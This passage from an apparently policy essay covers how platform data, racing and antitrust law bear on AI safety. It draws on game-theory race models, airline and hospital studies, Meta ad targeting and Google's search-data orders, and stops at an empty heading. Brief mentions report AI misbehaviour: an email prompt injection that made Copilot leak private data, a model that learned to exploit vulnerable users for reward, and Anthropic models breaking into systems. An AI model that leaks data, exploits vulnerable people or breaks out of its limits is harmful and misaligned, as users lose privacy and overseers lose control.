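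Someone who talks to Meta's assistant about hiking may see more hiking adverts and groups, according to The Decoder's *Meta will start using chatbot conversations to target ads*. Meta says it excludes sensitive subjects such as religion, health and political views. But ordinary subjects can reveal sensitive facts. A person who asks for hotels with wide doorways and a shower seat reveals something about their health without mentioning it. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) recounts earlier research showing that Facebook likes could predict personal traits fairly accurately. It isn't publicly known how well Meta's system avoids drawing such conclusions from chats.

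*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's new privacy policy also lets Meta use information from its other products to personalise its assistant, Meta AI. The policy extends to what other people tell the assistant about a user, so someone who never opens Meta AI can still appear in its records because a friend asked it for advice about them.

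Critics worry more about the incentive that chatbot advertising creates than about an advert for hiking boots, which does little harm. A company that sells advertising can earn more from an assistant that gets people to talk about themselves. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Meta's practice and suspend it.

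Meta shares this incentive with other companies. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, though its chief executive had once called advertising a last resort. A company that sells only subscriptions has less reason to prolong conversations, but it still has some, because it wants users to renew.

### What old records and new conversations reveal together

A platform's older records mostly show what people did, while conversations with an assistant often show why they did it and what they may do next. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant how to tell a newspaper about dangerous conditions at her hospital without losing her job. The conversation reveals her plan, but maybe not her name or the hospital's. Her social media and phone records show where she works and whom she knows, but not her plan. A company with both could work out who was planning to talk to a newspaper, which hospital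 she worked at, and whether any of her friends were journalists.

Language models also greatly reduce the labor needed for such searches. If an analyst needed ten minutes to read one person's records, reading a million people's records would take about 83 years of full-time work. A company with enough computing power could have a model do it in days. In the past, reading everything took so much work that most people were protected even when a company or government already had their data.

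Personal data matters most to the fear that a company or government could use AI to take control over people. Such a plan could fail because employees leak it, officials refuse to help or citizens organise against it. Combined personal records would help the people in charge find these opponents before the opponents acted. An AI model wouldn't need to be especially capable to find them, and it could still frighten people into silence even if it made many mistakes.

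An independent laboratory can also combine the two kinds of data if its assistant reads a user's email. Akbulut and colleagues note that assistants can already draw on data from other companies' apps. The user usually has to connect those accounts and can disconnect them later, which gives them more control than they have over a platform's own records. People who have emailed the user don't get to choose whether the assistant can read their messages.

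Access to email also creates a security risk. In 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could trick Microsoft's Copilot assistant into sending out private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but a similar attack could steal more from an assistant with access to more data.

Governments can demand the data a company stores. After a fatal arson attack in Denver, police had Google search its records for people who had looked up the address of the house, and Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence in 2023. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, which investigators wanted in order to identify the person behind particular prompts. Both cases involved serious crimes, but a government could make similar demands to identify protesters, and a platform company could supply their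 conversations, contacts and locations together.

A company can't hand over data that it has deleted or can't read. Meta said its advertising change did not affect its treatment of encrypted conversations, according to techyes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*. However, companies aren't always allowed to delete data. In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep even the chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence.

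### How much of this is special to platform companies

Laboratories without an older platform now hold some of the most intimate data. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. People also mention their employers, relatives and illnesses while asking for help, so a long chat history may contain much of what a platform's older records would add.

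Platform companies still have some data that laboratories lack. Their records go back further, cover people who don't use AI, and show who knows whom. Companies such as Google and Meta also have large advertising systems that use what they know about people to target messages to them. These differences matter little for failures like GPT-4o's, which require only a popular assistant and a rating button, but they matter more for surveillance, where a laboratory would have to rely on what users chose to tell it or connect to it.

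Companies also use personal data to protect people. A bank or shop can stop a theft because it knows a customer has never sent money to a certain country, and an AI company can estimate a user's age from how they write and what they ask. Suppose 100,000 of an assistant's million users are under 18. A check that recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for children would put 90,000 children and 45,000 adults into a restricted version. If more personal data halved the mistakes about adults, 22,500 fewer adults would have to prove their age to use the full version.

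An assistant that can recognise a vulnerable person can also stop flattering them or suggest that they talk to someone they trust. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model recognised vulnerable people and exploited them because its training rewarded that. A company can also keep protective uses of data separate from other uses, for example by not passing the data behind an age check to its advertising system.

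## Whether competition makes developers more careful

A data advantage can also affect safety by changing how far a company is ahead of its rivals. Competition sceptics think a comfortable lead gives a company time for testing, while competition optimists expect a company to take more care when its customers can leave. Economists have modelled both effects, and the companies' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence of how they work in practice.

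### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

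A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

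$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is Δ ahead and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as the leader's safety is no higher than:

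$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses this level of safety, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and more capable teams take more precautions.

The formulas give the following risks when enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1) and μ is 2, which means differences in skill can be up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

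| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, this happens because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, capability matters a lot, and enmity is low. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that can be careful without losing its lead.

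In this model, a data advantage would count as extra capability. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. If exclusive data widens its lead to 0.6, the risk falls to 40%. If the second-place team has the data instead and narrows the gap to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. Google and Meta were behind Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, so in this model their data would make the race safer only if it put one of them well ahead of the current leaders.

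### What a company does with its lead

In the race model, the leader always spends its lead on safety because it gains nothing by finishing earlier than it needs to. But a real company earns money by launching sooner, and most AI accidents would hurt other people more than the company.

Suppose the risk of a serious accident starts at 20% and halves with each month of testing. A company that is one month ahead of its rivals can reduce the risk to 10% before they catch up, and a company that is three months ahead can reduce it to 2.5%, though neither has to spend its lead on testing. The next table adds invented costs. An accident would cost the company $800 million and society as a whole $8 billion, and each month of delay costs the company $50 million in profit.

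| Month of testing | Risk before and after | Expected loss avoided by the company | Expected loss avoided by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% to 10% | $80 million | $800 million |
| Second | 10% to 5% | $40 million | $400 million |
| Third | 5% to 2.5% | $20 million | $200 million |

A company that cares only about profit would stop testing after one month, even with a three-month lead, because a second month of testing would cost more than it saves. The longer lead would make no difference to safety. The company would use all three months only if an accident would cost it at least $2 billion. Platform companies have more business to lose, so they might test for longer.

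A company can also respond to an improvement in safety by developing AI faster. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which explores work by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems. If a company is willing to accept a 5% risk and the discovery halves the risk at any given speed, the company may speed up until the risk is 5% again.

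*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents another model, in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model, subsidising the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably reduce risk unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors. Competition sceptics might want governments to help the most careful company stay ahead, but the small differences between the top three companies' safety grades would be a weak basis for choosing one.

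### When danger itself slows the race

A newer model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), allows companies to respond to each other over time, which changes the result. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, *g*. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress at rate α and fall with its rival's progress at rate β.

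The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the economists' single measure of how dangerous a race would be. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and cannot stay at a safe pace together. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while. Between the two, the firms may race or hold each other to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

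Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it waits, and both continue at a safe pace. If the leader expects its rival to race regardless, it earns about 1.5% more by racing immediately than by waiting and racing later, so it races instead of using the same lead for safety.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its newest models can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range of danger, firms then keep to a safe pace only if new models become public quickly enough. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing more powerful models than they had released, so this condition may be hard to meet.

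The model is more encouraging than *Racing to the Precipice*, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that a disaster would ruin both firms. A company has no such reason to hold back if the likely victims are other people, or if its managers don't believe in the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing laboratories would take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. In this analysis, more laboratories would make each one race harder, and a laboratory that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule for all of them. But if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capabilities,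 none could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace.

The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The results therefore depend on the assumption that competition is that strong, and can't be used to test it.

Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game that 338 people played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose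 it more often than players who were ahead.

Those patterns fit the sceptics' view that close rivals encourage each other to take risks. But the researchers found them while exploring the data after both of their preregistered hypotheses had failed. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can put strangers at risk too.

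### Customers who can leave and rivals who find faults

None of these race models includes customers who punish a careless company. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describe a family of models that does. In these models, a company that skips precautions moves faster but may be found out, and then nobody uses its product and it earns nothing that round.

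Suppose two companies split a $12 million market each round in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost $1 million, and a company without them is twice as fast. If both take precautions, each earns $5 million. If only one drops them, it earns $8 million if it isn't caught and nothing if it is. Dropping precautions is therefore more profitable only if the chance of being caught is below 37.5%. A large prize for finishing first could make it worthwhile even at a higher chance, because being caught once might cost less than losing the race.

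Competition can make a developer's faults more likely to be exposed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with some harmful requests, and OpenAI's researchers found that Claude refused to answer many factual questions when it was unsure. A monopolist has no rival with the skill and motive to look for its faults, although academics and governments can do some of the same work.

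A monopolist also loses fewer customers when its product is bad. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users, who each pay $20 a month, has a flaw that would cost $50 million to fix. If there is a good alternative, 10% of the users leave, and the company loses $200 million a month. If there is no alternative, only 1% stop using assistants altogether, and the company loses $20 million a month. The company with a competitor has a much stronger reason to fix the flaw quickly.

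In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek expected the most capable models to come from very few companies, because training costs so much and serving another customer costs little by comparison. They argued that because the market would discipline these companies less, regulators should make sure that their models meet standards for safety, privacy and reliability. They also wanted competition authorities to stop a dominant developer from extending its power into the products built on its models. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the two economists described the leading developers as competing fiercely but still saw economies of scale that could concentrate the market later. If they are right, developers may be hurrying now because of competition and could become complacent in a few years without it.

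### Banks, airlines and hospitals

Older industries provide more evidence than AI does about how competition affects safety. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. A banking licence was valuable when the law limited competition, and a bank that failed would lose it. As competition increased, banks had less to lose and took more risk. A profitable platform might likewise be cautious with AI because it has more to lose.

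John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló answered in 2005 that banks with little competition charge borrowers more, which can push them into riskier projects and make the banks' loans less safe. Economists still disagree about which effect is larger. Banks are also an unusual case because insurance protects most depositors, so customers have little reason to leave a reckless bank. Customers may also have little reason to leave a reckless AI developer when the harm falls on other people.

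Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller ones, so competition could reduce safety by lowering profits. Yet American airlines had no general increase in accidents after the government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978. Safety inspectors kept their powers, so airlines competing on price still had to meet the same safety rules.

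English hospitals provide better evidence for optimism about competition. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied a 2006 reform that gave National Health Service patients more choice of hospital. Death rates fell more where hospitals had more competitors nearby, and spending did not rise. The government set the prices, so hospitals had to compete for patients on quality.

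Competition can make companies less careful when their customers want them to break the rules. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. An AI company whose customers dislike refusals faces a similar temptation to allow requests it should refuse.

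These studies suggest that competition helps when customers can judge safety and are harmed when it fails, and that it does the least damage when inspectors enforce minimum safety standards. AI developers mostly lack such inspectors. The public may also tolerate more failures from AI. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), said that people don't accept airline crashes but do accept significant failures by AI. The largest difference between AI and the industries studied is that economists can count deaths and bank failures, but have no record of AI catastrophes to study.

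### How rivals have affected AI releases

The clearest evidence that rivals affect release dates comes from OpenAI. After DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT because Google's Gemini 3 was doing so well. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month but moved the date up, and the model came out on December 11.

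There are also signs of skipped testing, though moving a launch forward doesn't necessarily require it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers days to check its models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient.

Platform companies have also responded to rivals. Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but didn't release it to the general public, partly because its executives worried about the company's reputation. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, and the company opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. Google's delay is probably the best example of a secure platform company being patient,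 but it lasted only until a competitor threatened the company. Google may also have held back to protect its search advertising, which a chatbot could have undermined.

Anthropic, which was not a platform company, also held back a model. It had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in 2023, after the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

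Both kinds of company now allow for this kind of pressure in their written safety policies by making some precautions depend on their competitors'. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

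Competition didn't stop companies from pausing model training in 2026, at least briefly. Altman said that the breach at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic paused some training after break-ins by its own models (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). A technology commentator compared August 2026 with a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). Serious accidents seem to have led companies to pause when the general possibility of accidents had not.

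Employees at both platforms and laboratories report pressure to keep going. In July 2026, 1,171 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that automation. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Meta's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

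On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Two of them, Google and SpacexAI, were platform companies. Amodei wanted common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, including offices and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He also wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

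The formal agreement that followed was weaker. On September 29, Google, Meta and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan points out that the accord also sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much from going faster.

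By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released models that beat all earlier ones on Epoch AI's index. The calls for restraint didn't produce an obvious slowdown, though they may have led the companies to test those models for longer.

On this evidence, platform companies haven't behaved very differently from laboratories. Google and Anthropic both waited when they felt secure and hurried when they didn't. The known training pauses in 2026 were at OpenAI and Anthropic, but so were the incidents that prompted them. One difference may be the need to raise money. Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety, whereas Anthropic went ahead in November. Google and Meta didn't face that decision because they were already public companies with large profits.

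### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

Companies in a race might all prefer to slow down together. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to firms and gives a formula for their average payoff. For two firms with maximum enmity and a 42% risk of disaster, the average payoff is about 0.29. It would be 0.5 if they could make a binding agreement to be completely safe.

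Competition law makes such agreements risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"), but they automatically treat a few kinds as illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could fall into that group because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

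Safety may not be a good defence, even under the rule of reason. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to warn it about years of litigation.

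The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Each company can lawfully decide on its own to stop. The risk is greatest if they sign a formal agreement to stop together. The risk is intermediate if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and order a pause when one failed. The features that make a pause credible, such as notifying rivals and punishing those who cheat, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

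The September announcements led to a lawsuit within a week. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpacexAI and Google on behalf of everyone who pays for their assistants. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The customers' lawyers treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. By then, OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

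The plaintiffs described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) make the optimists' argument that a competitive market produces responsible companies. They accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own, but say an agreement among companies replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They are asking for triple damages, so if they won and 50 million subscribers had each lost $10 in value, the companies would owe $1.5 billion.

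AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but smaller developers would be the easiest to exclude.

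Many competition lawyers oppose an exemption but think official guidance would help. Most contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took this view. Such guidance could include letters in which the Justice Department reviews a proposed agreement in advance. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

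Under current law, a company with a three-month lead can use all of it for testing without asking anyone, but three evenly matched companies that agreed to do the same could end up in court. This gives sceptics of competition a practical argument for a secure leader, including one whose lead comes from platform data. Congress could remove this difference by requiring every frontier developer to stop when a model reaches a defined level of danger, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

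## What sharing platform data with rivals would do to safety

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to slow down together, but it can also require a leading company to share some of its data with rivals. Google is now under two such orders, one from a US court and one from the European Commission. Both aim to open up the search market and also let AI chatbot companies benefit.

### What the US court ordered

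The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to supply two kinds of data to "qualified competitors" at marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of supplying it. The first is a description of Google's web index that gives each page's address, its spam score, and when Google first saw and last visited it. The description leaves out the page's text, so rivals would still have to crawl the web themselves. The second is the user data behind Glue (Google's log of searches and clicks) and RankEmbed (its newer ranking model). Google must release this user data at least twice, and the court will decide exactly how many times.

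Rivals can also license Google's ranked search results for five years. In the first year, they may use the results for up to 40% of their US queries. The limit then falls, which is meant to push rivals to build their own search engines. The license covers only queries from human users, so it may exclude searches that an AI agent runs on its own.

A company can apply if it offers, or might start offering, a search engine, search advertising or an AI product in the US. One of the AI product's main functions must be answering questions on a wide range of subjects, so ChatGPT counts but an AI photo editor doesn't. The company also has to meet data security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest in competing with Google, and pose no risk to US national security. It must qualify again every year. Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in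 an opinion that Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI would have no trouble qualifying.

Google does not have to share Gemini's training data, because the government did not show at trial that search data made Gemini's answers better. Judge Mehta ruled that there can be "no remedy absent a factual basis to support it". Google also does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or post-trained language models.

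The judgment is less strict about how rivals may use the data. They may use it only to serve people through a search engine, search advertising or an AI product, but the judgment does not expressly forbid training a chatbot's model on it. The licence each rival must sign could still forbid it.

The judgment took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years, but it sets no date for the first release of user data. The governments that brought the case must first choose privacy safeguards, with advice from a committee of five experts, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Google has complained to the court that the governments' proposed measures go beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

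Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026, and by October it was asking the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). The governments want tougher remedies and object to the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). The states argue that if these payments continue, Google could use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future default positions (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so a decision was not imminent in early December.

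### Why the EU's order covers chatbots

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data, and Google began offering rivals a dataset in March 2024. PPC Land reports that only one company ever licensed the dataset, and that it took only a small sample. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted a binding decision specifying what Google must share and how.

The European Commission decided that the part of a chatbot that finds pages for grounding does the same work as an ordinary search engine, so the company behind the chatbot can receive data to improve that part. Google argued that chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines, but EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people enter queries on any subject to search, in principle, all websites, whatever format the results take.

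The Commission was also more confident than Judge Mehta that search data helps Google's AI. According to PPC Land, the Commission wrote in its decision that data from Google Search makes Google's chatbots better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe at finding web content. Better retrieval doesn't always produce better answers, so the Commission and the judge could both be right. The Commission also had less to prove, since the duty to share was already law.

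For each search that passes the privacy checks, recipients will get what the person typed, the results they saw and their positions, what they clicked, and roughly how long they stayed. Searches that produce AI Overviews are included, as is the first query of a session in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Conversations in the Gemini app stay with Google for now, although they would be much more useful than clicks for post-training a chatbot. Google must send the data in daily batches, but it can't release a search until at least seven days after it was made.

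Google wanted to charge for the data according to its value, but the Commission limited the price to the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return on the capital involved. Suppose sharing costs Google €10 million a year and ties up €5 million of capital, on which investors expect 8%. Five equal recipients would then pay about €2.1 million each, however much the data was worth to them. Google may add a profit margin when it charges very large companies.

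Google must start sharing the data in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). In late September, Google challenged the decision at the EU General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), from The News International. There was no sign of a ruling on that request by early December.

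### Five searches under two privacy rules

Google's earlier dataset failed mainly because of how Google protected privacy. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. A search that 30 people have made is unlikely to identify any one of them, but most searches are too unusual to meet that threshold.

The Commission's method tests the parts of a query instead. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, then splits the rest into single words. Google can release the query if each part has appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users, even if nobody else has combined them. The table applies both rules to five invented searches. Each person counted typed the search once.

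| Search (invented) | People who typed it | Google's earlier rule | Commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiler service cork | 40 | Released | Released |
| boiler fault code e119 | 12 | Removed | Released |
| boiler pressure drops every night | 5 | Removed | Released |
| pregnant and scared to tell my boss | 1 | Removed | Released |
| aoife brannigan 14 larch lane | 1 | Removed | Removed |

Google's rule removes four of the five distinct queries, or 80%, but only 19 of the 59 searches, or 32%. Similarly, Google's privacy rules removed 90–100% of distinct queries and 30–40% of all searches from its real dataset, according to PPC Land. The remaining queries were mostly popular ones, which a smaller search engine already receives often enough to answer well. The fault code query would have been more useful to a rival, which might see it only once or twice a year.

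The Commission's rule removes only the name and address, assuming that more than 50 people have included "e119" in a search. Using real data, the Commission calculated that testing the parts of each query would remove 10–20% of distinct queries.

Google later offered to replace each rare query with the most similar common one. In the Commission's example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which Google's software rated as 97% similar even though it no longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

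### Google's objection

Removing rare words doesn't solve the whole problem. Google argued that a combination of common words can still identify someone. The pregnancy search, for example, names nobody on its own, but it could expose the person who typed it if someone linked it to her other searches, such as those for her employer and her street. AOL, an internet company, made the mistake of allowing such links in 2006, when it published search logs that gave each user a number. Readers could see all of one person's searches together, including those for a surname and a local neighbourhood.

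The European Commission therefore requires Google to strip out account names, device identifiers and exact times, and to send the records in random order. Google can link at most three queries, and only when they are closely related, such as when someone corrects a spelling. Each record must also come from a group of at least 1,000 signed-in users who searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If the group is too small, Google replaces the region with the country, and removes the record if the group is still too small. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

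Google says this isn't enough. In a public statement quoted in Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026), it objects to having to share private search history "without sufficient anonymization". It also objects that users neither know about the sharing nor have consented to it, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). In April, Google told journalists that its security team had taken less than two hours to link searches to named people under the Commission's draft scheme, in some cases along with details such as a pregnancy.

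According to PPC Land, the Commission responded that Google had tested the scheme for at least two months with a team of 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts and a great deal of computing power. It said Google's examples were carefully chosen worst cases, and that Google never showed it could pick a particular person and find their searches. The Commission also tightened the scheme after the April draft.

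The Commission's experts tried to identify which searches came from the same person. For searches on similar subjects, their success rate was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000. Linking unrelated searches would reveal the most about someone's life, but the experts did little better than guessing when they tried.

Neither side's tests settle the matter. Google has a commercial reason to resist sharing, and it confirmed that it had paid several people who responded to the Commission's consultation. But the Commission's experts read only five of 30,000 possible groups in one experiment. For another, their report gave a success rate of 20% for very similar searches in a group of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. Language models are likely to get better at this kind of matching, and a recipient can keep each search for 13 months.

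Some groups that want Google to share data with rivals have also asked for clearer privacy rules. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), a research centre, called the April draft an important first step but wanted a better framework for anonymisation. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from the privacy think tank CIPL, warns that EU authorities are working on the same question in three places without always coordinating. If they settle on different standards, Google could comply with one EU rule while breaking another.

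### How sharing could change the danger

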